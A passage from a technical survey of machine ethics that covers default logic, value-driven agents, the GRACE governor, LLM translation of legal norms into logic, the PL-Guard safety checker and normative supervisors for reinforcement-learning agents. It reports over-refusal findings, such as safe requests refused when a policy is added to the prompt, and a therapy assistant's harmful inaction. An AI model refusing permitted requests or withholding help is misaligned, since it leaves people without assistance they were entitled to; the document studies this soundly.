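John Horty, the philosopher behind the asparagus example, gives a related account in his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*. He represents a reason as a defeasible rule, or default. The default "dangerous reading → alert the nurse" means that a dangerous reading is a reason to alert the nurse. Some defaults have priority over others. Roughly, given the facts and a set of defaults that the agent has accepted, a default is binding if it meets three conditions:

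- The facts and the conclusions of the accepted defaults establish its premise, in which case Horty calls it triggered.
- They do not establish the opposite of its conclusion.
- No triggered default of higher priority supports the opposite.

A set of defaults is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in light of that same set. Suppose the app has a second default, "no consent → do not alert the nurse", with lower priority. On the night of the dangerous reading, both defaults are triggered and the first defeats the second. The only stable set contains the first default, so the app should alert the nurse. The premise of that default, the dangerous reading, is also the reason for the alert. The program can therefore explain its decision without a separate module to reconstruct its grounds, and it can also report the reason it overrode.

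Without a priority between the two defaults, there are two stable sets, one for each. Horty considers two readings of such cases, which correspond to credulous and skeptical output in input/output logic. The app has both conflicting duties under the credulous reading and neither under the skeptical one.

Priorities can themselves be conclusions of defaults. One default might give priority to health when the reading is above an emergency level, and another might give priority to consent when the user has expressly refused contact. A default can also exclude a reason from consideration. For example, if the cuff was loose, the reading is no reason to alert anyone. Horty's logic does not specify where the priorities come from, so a designer can base them on values.

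### A preference principle learned from cases

People who cannot state a general ranking may still agree about particular cases. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson's value-driven agent relies on this. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe a version for a robot that assists an elderly person. The robot has six possible actions:

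- recharge its battery
- remind the patient to take medication
- engage a patient who has not moved for some time
- warn the patient that it will notify an overseer
- notify the overseer
- wait for a task

It has ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication", and seven duties, including preventing harm, respecting autonomy and staying ready for work.

A decision tree uses the robot's perceptions to give each action a whole-number score for each duty. The score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A preference principle then compares actions two at a time. The principle consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference in score for every duty. It prefers one action to another if the differences between their scores meet all the minimums in at least one clause. The robot ranks its actions by this principle and performs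 the highest-ranked one.

A small invented version has two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Under one clause, an action is preferable to another if it is at least 1 point better at preventing harm and no more than 2 points worse for autonomy. Under the other clause, it is preferable if it is no worse at preventing harm and at least 1 point better for autonomy. In this example, the patient has refused a medicine.

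| Medicine | Action | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drug | Warn the patient | 1 | −1 |
| Heart drug | Leave the patient alone | −1 | 1 |
| Vitamin pill | Warn the patient | 0 | −1 |
| Vitamin pill | Leave the patient alone | 0 | 1 |

For the heart drug, warning is 2 points better at preventing harm and 2 points worse for autonomy, so it is preferable under the first clause. For the vitamin pill, leaving the patient alone is preferable under the second clause. Unlike a ranking that always puts preventing harm first, the minimums also limit how much of the patient's autonomy the robot may sacrifice. If an action prevented even more harm but was 4 points worse for autonomy, it would not be preferable under either clause.

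A program learns the principle from pairs of actions where ethicists agree on which is preferable. It starts with the lowest possible minimums, which rule nothing out. It then raises them until no clause covers an action that the ethicists rejected, while making sure that some clause still covers each action they preferred. The resulting principle is correct for all the training cases but may be wrong for new ones.

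A learned principle may not produce a consistent order. In the invented version, three actions might score (2, −2), (1, 0) and (0, 2) for harm and autonomy. The principle ranks the first above the second and the second above the third, but ranks neither the first nor the third above the other. A simple sorting routine could therefore put either the first or the third on top, depending on the list's initial order. A designer should test a learned principle for this problem before relying on the sort.

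The original agent could not explain its choices, because much of its knowledge was implicit in the decision tree and the cases. Liao, Anderson and Anderson therefore reconstruct it as a system of arguments. The argument for each action assumes that the action's duty scores are acceptable. If the principle ranks a rival action higher, the argument for the rival attacks that assumption. The arguments that survive correspond to the actions the agent would choose, and the agent can explain why it rejected an action by citing the better rival and the clause that ranks it higher. The reconstruction also covers reasoning about the facts, so the agent can detect and handle inconsistent information.

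### Who sets the ranking?

All these methods need a ranking, a set of priorities or a body of judged cases. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest inferring a society's ranking from its court decisions and from the fables and parables it uses to teach children. They do not propose learning it statistically from large numbers of cases, because that method finds rules and they are interested in the rare cases where an agent should break one.

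A society's prevailing ranking of values may be unjust. Bench-Capon and Modgil's model of how norms develop includes a feudal stage, in which a value called deference gives the powerless a reason to hand over their food. They acknowledge that some rankings are morally unacceptable, so somebody has to judge the ranking as well as discover it.

The value-driven agent takes its judgements only from cases on which ethicists agree. It therefore has the least guidance where they disagree, which is where a designer most needs help. Jiminy lets more people take part and lets stakeholders criticise each other's norms. But someone must still write the rules that determine whose view prevails when the first two steps fail.

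Whoever labels the arguments also has power over the result. If the manufacturer could attach the value of legality to its argument against calling the police, the two sets in the smart-home example would tie under the democratic rule. People therefore need a way to challenge such labels. In *Arguments about Values*, Verheij (2013) proposes a logic in which people can argue about whether an argument promotes a value.

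### Preferences that change during operation

A single ranking may not suit every situation. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) discusses a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights give better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on people's privacy. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, and privacy matters more near houses than over a nature reserve. Autili and colleagues conclude that designers should not settle such trade-offs permanently before release.

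One proposal is that a drone should treat ethical preferences as requirements and update them during use, through negotiation between the parties or their representatives. These requirements must stay within the law and safety rules, which negotiation cannot change. Designers must then specify how the system learns of preferences, detects conflicts between them and revises its behaviour.

If designers can foresee that privacy matters more near houses, they can solve part of the problem more simply by writing this into a norm or into one of Horty's defaults about priorities. Sileno and Zurek's architecture also makes conflict resolution depend on the situation. One function takes the norms, the values and the current state, and returns overriding rules for that state. A second function can rewrite the rule base to include the results, so a machine would not have to weigh values when it has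 little time.

Negotiation is more useful for changes that nobody foresaw, such as a new community event under the drone's flight path. But Autili and colleagues offer a research agenda, with no working method yet. Their open questions include how to update preferences without letting people manipulate the system, how to represent those who are affected but don't take part, and how to ensure that negotiations reach an agreement. For a car that has a second to react, any negotiation has to happen beforehand.

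### What force the norms keep

If values can override any norm, the norms may seem redundant. An agent that breaks a norm whenever its values favour doing so is just maximising value, and it loses the predictability and ease of checking that norms were meant to provide. Hare's view of norms as stored conclusions only partly answers this objection, because the agent must still know when to stop applying a norm and think again. If it has to weigh the values each time to find out, the norm saves no effort.

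One remedy is for the app to reconsider a norm only when its acceptable set is empty or a sensor detects one of a few listed emergencies. This is quick and easy to audit, but it misses unlisted emergencies.

Sileno and Zurek also mention the option of overriding a norm only when the gain in value, or the harm avoided, exceeds a threshold. In the earlier example, breaking the consent norm to help the research group would raise the score from 6 to 9, a gain of 3, so with a threshold of 10 the app follows the norm. Suppose that on the night of the dangerous reading, alerting the nurse scores 20 and the best action compatible with consent scores 4. The gain is 16, so the app alerts the nurse. A threshold of zero would make the app a maximiser, and an infinite threshold would make the norm absolute. Designers can set a different threshold for each norm and reserve infinite thresholds for the outer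 limit that Autili and colleagues describe.

A threshold is only as reliable as the estimates the agent compares with it. Someone who wants the readings could mislead the app about how many lives the research will save. The app should therefore log each override as a violation of the consent norm, as it would log any other violation, rather than treat the norm as if it had never applied. People can then review the overrides and adjust the threshold.

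Thresholds can also apply to each value separately. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) give an agent a minimum for each value, and the agent accepts only outcomes that meet every minimum. If the minimum is 1 for privacy and 2 for law enforcement, an outcome that scores 2 and 1 fails, while one that scores 1 and 3 passes. If applied to overrides, such minimums would prevent a large gain in one value from offsetting a severe loss in another. They can also rule out every option, which brings back the problem of an empty acceptable set.

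Under the formal definition, an outcome fails only if its score is below the minimum, and a missing score does not count as below it. An outcome that nobody has assessed for privacy therefore passes the privacy test. A designer who uses this filter to control overrides should make missing scores fail.

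## Matching concrete actions to the kinds of act that norms name

The methods described so far, including Sileno and Zurek's formula, assume that somebody has already matched each of the machine's options to a kind of act. Written norms use words such as "deceive", "share" and "protect", whereas a machine sends motor commands, calls software functions or produces text. If the health app classifies its backup as storage when it is a transfer to a company, a valid proof that storage is permitted does not show that the transfer is permitted.

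In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) recall the philosopher Donald Davidson's observation that the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Norms mostly concern descriptions like "committing murder", while machines mostly store descriptions like "moving a finger".

### Three formal devices

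A constitutive norm has the form "X counts as Y in context C". X is something the machine can detect or do, Y is a term that appears in other norms, and C limits when X counts as Y. For example, a tap on "yes" counts as consent if the screen has shown an explanation of what the app will share. Constitutive norms do not forbid anything by themselves, but they can form chains. The tap counts as consent, and consent to share with a doctor counts as approval of that doctor, which the consent norm requires.

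A labelling function takes a state and returns the relevant facts that hold in it. A car's state may consist of thousands of sensor readings, which the function reduces to labels such as "in a 50 km/h zone" and "travelling at 70 km/h". Alcaraz describes a learning agent, designed by Neufeld, that receives labels for each state it visits. Constitutive norms then determine from the labels whether the agent has committed a violation.

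Some kinds of act can't be identified from any single state. Whether dialling a number counts as reporting a danger depends on who answers and what the machine then tells them. A designer can therefore define a kind of act by a formula about a whole course of action. "Reporting the danger" could mean that at some step the emergency service receives the person's location, and "protecting the location" could mean that no step passes it to anyone. Before each command, the machine then has to work out whether the command can begin a course of action that satisfies the formula, which is hard when the outcome depends on other people.

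### One command, two verdicts

Suppose the health app has a command that encrypts a reading with a key only the user holds and copies it to a company's server. The user has approved only the doctor as a recipient. Two norms regulate the app's conduct:

- The app must not send readings to anyone the user has not approved.
- The app must keep a safe copy of every reading outside the phone. (The upload is the only way to do this.)

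The designer considers two constitutive norms and an exception:

- C1: Copying a reading to a company's server counts as sending it to the company.
- C2: Copying a reading to a server counts as keeping a safe copy.
- Exception to C1: If only the user can decrypt the copy, the copying does not count as sending.

| Constitutive norms in force | What the upload counts as | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | sending the reading to the company | forbidden |
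| C2 | keeping a safe copy | obligatory |
| C1 and C2 | both | forbidden and obligatory |
| C1, C2 and the exception | keeping a safe copy | obligatory |

The command, the server and the two norms of conduct are the same in every row.

A designer who notices the conflict in the third row might rank the duty to keep copies above the consent norm. Tonight, this ranking gives the same verdict as the exception, but it would also let the app upload readings that the company can read. The exception applies only where encryption removes the danger. Whether to accept the exception depends on what privacy means. Encryption keeps the reading secret, but a user who thinks of privacy as control may object that the app copied it without asking.

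### Act types in GRACE

GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, is a design by Jahn and colleagues that separates an AI agent's moral reasoning from its pursuit of a task. It describes behaviour at three levels:

- A primitive action is an operation the agent executes directly, such as dialling a number.
- A macro action is a sequence of primitive actions and the states between them.
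- A macro action type is a formula that is true of some sequences and false of others, such as "report the risk of harm".

The moral module reasons only about types of act. It stores rules under which a fact is a reason for a type of act, along with priorities among those rules, and reasons with a version of Horty's default logic. The rules contain variables, as in "if X is private information, protect X". When an observation arrives, the module fills in the variables, finds the rules whose conditions hold, and uses the priorities to derive the permitted types. A decision-making module, which can be a language model, then chooses a primitive action that serves the task and fits a permitted type. A component called the Guard blocks actions that don't fit, such as a call that is meant to report a danger but goes to the wrong number.

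A moral adviser, either a person or a committee, corrects the agent case by case. The adviser names the action, the type of act expected instead, and the reason. If the moral module derived the wrong permitted types, it adds a rule from that reason to the expected type and ranks it above the rules that applied in the case. If the permitted types were right but the action did not fit them, the module passes the correction to the other components.

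Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with a rule to protect private information and a stronger rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes.

1. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the only permitted type is to protect it. An effective call for help would reveal the location, and the assistant does nothing.
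2. The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule.
3. The patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. The new rule defeats the privacy rule, but no priority settles its conflict with the rule about wishes. The module permits both reporting the danger and following the wish.

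In the third step, Jahn and colleagues suppose that the decision-making module chooses to call for help. The moral module would also have permitted it to do nothing, so the component built to pursue the task makes the most serious choice in the example. The adviser could rank reporting above the patient's wishes, but only after seeing the case.

The failure in the first step may also come from a poor description. On the view of privacy as contextual integrity, telling an emergency service the location of a person in danger does not breach privacy. A constitutive norm to that effect would permit the call and still forbid telling anyone else. The adviser's ranking instead overrides the privacy rule for that location, so the rule no longer limits who may learn it.

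### A robot on a bridge

Jahn and colleagues report that two proof-of-concept implementations, one using reinforcement learning and one using language models, show that the approach is feasible, but they give no figures. Dargasz (2025) reports results for a reinforcement-learning version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a thesis on an earlier form of the design.

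In Dargasz's simulation, a robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge by bumping into them, and other people can fall into the water from the shore. A labelling function indicates whether anyone is on the bridge and whether anyone is in the water. A simulated judge taught the robot two duties, not to push people and to rescue those in the water, and to give rescue priority.

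In 1,000 test runs, the robot always delivered the package. Someone fell into the water in 631 runs, and the robot rescued them each time. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, the same as the number of conflicts it detected between its duties.

Those conflicts depend on how the program defines a rescue. Two duties conflict in a state if no action is a suitable first step for both. The duty not to push usually leaves several suitable actions. The duty to rescue leaves only one, the move chosen by a neural network that has learned to clear the water as fast as possible. Suppose a person is standing directly below the robot on the bridge and the fastest route leads down:

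- Suitable for the rescue: move down.
- Suitable for not pushing: wait or move up.

The lists have no action in common, so the program finds a conflict and gives priority to the rescue, and the robot pushes the person off. But in this simulation, the robot could have waited one step and still arrived in time. A comparison agent, trained on a weighted sum of rewards for delivery, rescue and not pushing, waited. It pushed nobody in 1,000 runs and carried out a rescue in all 874 runs where one was needed.

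If "rescue" had meant "reach the person in time", waiting would have satisfied both duties, and many of the 44 conflicts would probably have disappeared. Dargasz assumes that the judge does not know how long a person can stay afloat, which is a reason to hurry. Even so, a better definition might have made the designer's ranking of duties unnecessary.

The robot and the judge also interpreted the same duties differently. For the judge, not pushing people meant not entering the bridge or moving on it while anyone else was there. The robot had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge expected the robot to start with whoever had fallen in first, but the robot started with the nearest person because it earned its reward only when nobody was left in the water. The judge therefore kept correcting a robot whose duties and priorities were already right. Adding another rule about reasons cannot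 fix this mismatch, so GRACE directs some corrections to the other components.

The simulation also supplied its labels without error. A real robot would have to recognise from camera images that someone is in the water.

### Turning written norms into logic

Designers increasingly use language models to write the formal rules. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) mention anecdotal evidence that an experienced person can encode only four or five pages of legal text a day. They had several models translate 22 passages of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic.

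Every term in the models' output had the right deontic label (obligation, permission or prohibition), but the models had more trouble with the rules' conditions. An expert version contained 52 rules, and the best attempts reproduced 36 of them (69%) with both the right conditions and the right conclusion. In those attempts, between 63% and 80% of the generated rules had a match in the expert version. Cross-references were a recurring source of error. For example, the code lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a fact for "complied with clause (c)" but did not use it when they translated clause (c), so a reasoner could not establish that the company had complied.

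Some of the mismatches were correct rules that the experts had left out, and the models were marked down for them. Human translators also disagree. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a shared vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%.

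Smaller models can get even the deontic label wrong. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters labelled 443 rules from institutional policies by type with 86.9% accuracy. It labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, which the paper attributes to the ambiguity of "may". In the health app, such an error could turn "the clinic may share readings with a specialist" into a duty to share them. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples of the same rules reached 90.3% accuracy.

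Written norms also rely on unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from confidentiality agreements. One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. This follows only if we assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

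Wang and colleagues had five models translate pairs of a clause and a claim into logic. A solver, a program that checks whether formulas can be true together, then determined whether the clause implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. With translations by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the solver's answer was right 74.5% of the time. With the other four models, accuracy ranged from 42% to 60%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. The translations often left out assumptions that the conclusion needed.

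All five models scored higher when they produced the verdict themselves after translating, but the solver's output sometimes did not support their verdicts. A designer should therefore run the solver separately rather than rely on a model's prediction of the solver's output.

### Adding the facts of a case

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could translate both the rules and the facts of a case into a program in the logic language Prolog, which then computed the answer. On a set of hard cases, OpenAI's o3 scored highest on both US tax calculations (44.4%) and airline baggage fees (90.8%).

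Adding worked examples to the prompt raised o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8% but lowered its score on taxes from 44.4% to 15.2%, so the two tasks needed different prompts. Many of the faulty programs ran without crashing but gave wrong answers, so a designer cannot rely on crashes to reveal errors. Dou and colleagues chose these cases for their difficulty, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5.2, so today's models may well do better.

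Prolog treats each fact as simply true or false. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, instead attach a probability to each fact. Their system checks a language model's answers against a safety policy in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer to the user's request.
2. For each of 16 possible facts, such as "the user asks for help with wrongdoing" or "the answer refuses", a language model receives the request, the draft and a description of the fact. The system compares the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the fact gets a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
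3. ProbLog, a version of Prolog with probabilities, applies the policy's rules. One says that an answer is unsafe if the user asks for help with wrongdoing and the answer gives instructions. Another says that an answer refuses too much if the request only uses figurative language and the answer is a refusal.
4. If any rule about unsafe answers reaches a probability above 0.5, the model must refuse or rewrite its draft. Otherwise, if any rule about excessive refusal does, the model must answer helpfully. If neither happens, the draft can stand.

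The system uses only the strongest rule because combining many weak ones could cause a false alarm. If ten independent rules each have a 10% chance of applying, the chance that at least one applies is 65%.

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests, with another language model scoring the final answers.

| Method | Safe requests refused or needlessly limited | Unsafe requests answered with harmful guidance |
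|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model judges the draft as a whole | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard prevented more harmful answers than the single judge but refused nearly three times as many safe requests. Both took roughly 30 seconds per request. PL-Guard did worse on both measures with 4 facts than with 16, and did no better with 24.

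The system's records show how it reached each decision. When one user asked how to blow up a balloon, the model's draft response was a refusal. The system assigned a probability of 0.867 that the draft was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. The product, about 0.54, was just above the threshold, so the model answered the question instead.

Another user asked how to obtain someone else's official record. The system assigned a probability of 0.060 to a harmful request and 0.107 to harmful instructions, which gave a probability of 0.006 for an unsafe answer. It therefore kept its draft, which told the user which government office to contact. The test counted this as a failure, though Chatterji and colleagues note that referring someone to the proper authority is arguably safe. If it was a failure, the rules were not at fault, because they produced the correct result for the probabilities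 they were given.

### How errors carry through

Suppose the health app forbids an upload when the data are readable, the recipient is outside the clinic, and the user has not agreed. If the app classifies each of these three conditions correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. With ten such classifications, it gets all of them right in about 60% of cases. If the errors are related, for example because one blurred image misleads several classifiers, the figure for three classifications could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how often the errors coincide.

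The form of the norm determines which mistakes are common. The app misses about 14% of forbidden uploads, because misclassifying any one condition makes the prohibition seem not to apply. It wrongly blocks only about 4.5% (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95) of uploads that meet only two of the three conditions. A stricter norm could instead permit an upload only when the data are encrypted, the recipient is inside the clinic and the user has agreed. The app would then block about 14% of permitted uploads and let through about 4.5% of uploads that lack just one safeguard.

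One response is to refer uncertain cases to a human. The health app can ask its user whether to make the backup, but there is no time to ask anyone when a car is about to collide with something. Dou and colleagues suggest a similar but untested arrangement in which a small model passes uncertain cases to a stronger one. Either arrangement helps only if the cases the machine gets wrong are also ones it treats as uncertain. The request for another person's record would not have triggered a question, because the probabilities of harm were so low.

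The machine could also treat doubtful actions as forbidden. Like the restrictive default, this can do harm, as the adviser objected to the therapy assistant's inaction in the first step. Caution can also make the machine less useful in ordinary use. In the PL-Guard test, adding the policy to the prompt prevented every harmful answer, but a third of the safe requests did not get a proper answer.

Carrying probabilities through the logic lets the designer account for how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes programs that take uncertain facts, whose probabilities a neural network can supply, and compute the probability that an action is safe. Suppose the app gives each of the three conditions for a forbidden upload a probability of 0.7. If it rounds each one up to "true", it will treat the upload as certainly forbidden.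 If it multiplies them, the probability that the upload is forbidden is 0.343, and a threshold of 0.5 would allow it. But suppose a privacy breach is five times as bad as a missed backup. The expected loss is then 0.343 × 5 = 1.7 from uploading and 0.657 × 1 = 0.66 from not uploading, so the app should not upload.

These calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities they use. Chatterji and colleagues caution that their scores are uncalibrated, so facts with a score of 0.9 need not be true nine times out of ten. ProbLog also assumes that its uncertain facts are independent, as *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) explains. If a designer lists "the recipient is a company" and "the recipient is a business" as separate facts, each with a probability of 0.9, the program calculates a probability of 0.81 that both are true. The correct figure is 0.9, because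 they are the same fact.

Probabilities cannot make up for a fact missing from the list. After the request for the official record, Chatterji and colleagues proposed adding facts about whether a record belongs to a third party and whether the user is authorised to see it. A designer can add such facts, and rules that use them, without retraining the language model.

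## Keeping to norms at run time and in training

PL-Guard's 30 seconds per request may be acceptable in a chat, but a machine that moves among people has much less time. Suppose a hospital robot's control loop runs ten times a second, which gives the robot 100 milliseconds to sense its surroundings, choose an action and send the command. If it has 40 possible actions and a reasoner needs 5 milliseconds to check each one, checking them all takes 200 milliseconds, and the robot has to move before the checks are finished.

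The robot could instead rank its actions by how well they serve its task, check them in that order and stop at the first one that complies. If that is the third action, checking takes 15 milliseconds. If no action complies, the robot has to check all 40, so the designer needs a cutoff, say after 12 checks, and a fallback that people have examined in advance, such as slowing to a halt. Some reasoners can judge all the actions in a single run. The designer can also avoid reasoning at run time, either by computing the verdicts before the robot starts work or by training the robot to comply.

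### What complexity results tell an engineer

Complexity theory describes how the worst-case time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. The logics used for norms differ widely in complexity.

| Question | Worst case |
|---|---|
| What follows from a set of rules in propositional defeasible logic? | linear time |
| Are norms in standard deontic logic consistent, if no obligation contains another? | NP-complete |
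| Are they consistent, if obligations can contain obligations? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does an answer set program have an answer set? | NP-complete, or harder if conclusions can contain "or" |
| Does a statement follow in higher-order logic? | no program can always decide |

Michael Maher proved the linear-time result in 2001. Roughly, the program keeps a count of each rule's unproved conditions. Whenever it proves a statement, it lowers the count for every rule that has that statement as a condition. It therefore handles each occurrence of a statement only a fixed number of times. Governatori and colleagues later extended the result to obligations and permissions.

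Standard deontic logic allows statements to be combined freely with "and", "or" and "not", so a program may have to search through many combinations of true and false statements. "NP-complete" means, roughly, that a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard.

Under a linear-time result, doubling the rules at most roughly doubles the worst-case time. The result does not establish whether that time is 1 millisecond or 1 second, and it excludes the work of turning sensor data into facts. It also applies only after a program has replaced general rules with rules about particular things. For example, with 20 robots and 30 beds, the norm "no robot may block another robot's way to a bed" becomes 20 × 19 × 30 = 11,400 separate rules.

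However, a bad worst case may never occur in practice. An answer set solver may take milliseconds to give an answer for a robot with a few dozen norms. Available software also matters, and Hatschka and colleagues note that most deontic logics other than defeasible deontic logic lack efficient provers.

### The normative supervisor

A normative supervisor is a separate reasoning module that tells an agent which of its available actions comply with the norms. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed one in 2021 for agents that have already learned a task. They tested it on the game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. After eating a special power pellet, the player can also eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers added a norm that forbids this. The supervisor works as follows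 at each move:

1. The agent reports its state and its available moves (north, south, east, west or stop).
2. A translator turns the state into facts, such as "Pac-Man is at (2, 3)", "a ghost is at (2, 5)" and "the ghost can be eaten".
3. The translator adds the norms. Since the ban on eating ghosts does not mention moves, constitutive norms connect the two. If an edible ghost is within one step of the cell to the north, moving north counts as eating it.
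4. A theorem prover called SPINdle applies the proof rules of defeasible deontic logic and concludes that moving north is forbidden.
5. The supervisor removes that move from the list. The agent then uses its policy, the rule it has learned for choosing moves, to pick the best of the rest.

One run of the prover checks all five moves. If the prover finds that all of them are forbidden, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. For each move, it assumes that the move is obligatory and counts how many rules the prover then applies and how many are defeated. The move's score is the number of rules applied minus the number defeated, and the agent may choose among the moves with the highest score.

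*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) traces this idea to a principle that a seventh-century Indian philosopher applied to conflicts among the commands of the Vedas. The idea's weakness is that it counts rules regardless of how serious they are, so a designer who writes one ban as two rules gives that ban twice the weight.

The score can, however, take account of repair duties. In one recorded position, a ghost stood just east of Pac-Man and another was around a corner to the northwest, so no move complied with the norms. The researchers then added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Moving east or west now broke two norms and stopping broke one, so the supervisor allowed only "stop".

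### Results and timings in the game

Neufeld and colleagues trained an agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000 games for each set of norms.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | about 790, none of them blue |
| Eat no ghosts, but after eating one you may eat more | 91.4% | 1,232 | 97 |
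| Eat no ghosts, and keep away from power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts hardly affected how often the agent won, but it unavoidably lowered the score, because eating ghosts is worth up to 800 points a game. Nearly all the violations in the supervisor's logs happened when the agent was trapped between two edible ghosts. The researchers prove that compliance is impossible only in this situation and in one kind of dead end. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it let the agent walk into these traps.

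A designer can add foresight by writing norms against entering dangerous places, though these norms can also make the agent lose, as the last row of the table shows. The agent could still have won without touching a power pellet, but it had not learned that the supervisor would block the way. When the supervisor removed its best move, its second-best move was sometimes to stop, so it stood still until a ghost ate it.

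When one violation made it permissible to eat further ghosts, the agent committed 55 violations and permissibly ate 42 more ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points changed what the agent learned and led it into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation.

On a laptop, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most in the tests with the ban on all ghosts. The least-bad step, which was rarely needed, took 45.6 milliseconds on average and up to 114. In a 100-millisecond loop, the average run would leave plenty of time, but the slowest would leave only 3 milliseconds for everything else, and the slowest least-bad step would miss the deadline by itself. The rule sets rarely had more than 50 rules, yet the slowest run took 88 times as long as the average. An engineer can't predict such differences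 from a linear-time theorem and has to measure them on the machine's own hardware.

Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with an answer set solver. Answer set programming has higher worst-case complexity, but the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds under the ban on eating any ghosts. The two versions also encode the norms differently, so this does not compare the logics alone. For the ban on eating only blue ghosts, the figures they give for the original supervisor match a preliminary run of only 100 games. In the full test, the original supervisor won 89.3% of its games and ate no blue ghosts, so the newer version has no clear advantage under that ban.

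### Counting violations and breaking ties

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) presents a newer supervisor that uses the solver *deolingo*. For each available action, the solver works out which facts and duties would hold if the agent took it. The supervisor counts the unmet duties and broken prohibitions, and keeps only the actions with the fewest. If several actions tie and all of them break some norm, it can compare the values behind the broken norms.

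In one example, a taxi with a passenger is caught in a hurricane. It has a duty to reach the destination, to the east, and a duty to reach safety, to the west. Either direction breaks the same number of norms, but safety ranks above doing one's job, so the supervisor selects west. It can explain the choice to the passenger by listing the norms each direction would break and stating the ranking that decided it.

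Over 100 test runs, the supervisor reduced the average number of violations per run from 20.0 to 14.2, but the share of passengers delivered fell from 98% to 55%. The taxi sometimes waited so long in a safe place that time ran out. The violation count is also hard to interpret, because a taxi breaks the duty to be at a safe place on every step of the way there, even if it drives straight to the shelter. Violations of the duty to head towards safety are better evidence that the supervisor works, since they fell from an average of 7 per run to zero.

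### Earlier designs: a veto and a ranking

In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sits between the robot's controller and its weapons. It lets the robot fire only if some obligation requires it and firing would break no prohibition drawn from the laws of war and the robot's rules of engagement. If both conditions hold, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least damage to civilians and their surroundings. In a simulated test, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked it from firing.

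This is a restrictive default for one kind of action. It works well under deadlines, because the robot does not fire if the reasoning takes too long.

In 2016, Louise Dennis and colleagues published a different design for machines, such as unmanned aircraft, that may have no harmless option. Their agent ranks ethical principles by seriousness, and each plan lists the principles it would violate. Suppose an aircraft with a failing engine can land on a road with cars or in a field with cattle. If harming people ranks as worse than harming animals, the agent chooses the field.

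They then verified the agent by model checking, in which a program explores every state that another program can reach and tests whether a property holds in all of them. They checked that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. An aircraft that mistakes a crowd for cattle would therefore still pass the check. The number of cases to explore also doubles with each yes-or-no belief the designer adds.

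The supervisor filters actions, as the governor does, and looks for the lesser evil, as the agent of Dennis and colleagues does. Unlike both, it uses a logic made for exceptions and repair duties, and it controls an agent that has learned how to choose its actions. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) applies model checking to learning agents. One of its algorithms checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations, and the other modifies the agent's policy until the policy meets them. The paper demonstrates both algorithms on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural policies.

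### Computing the verdicts beforehand

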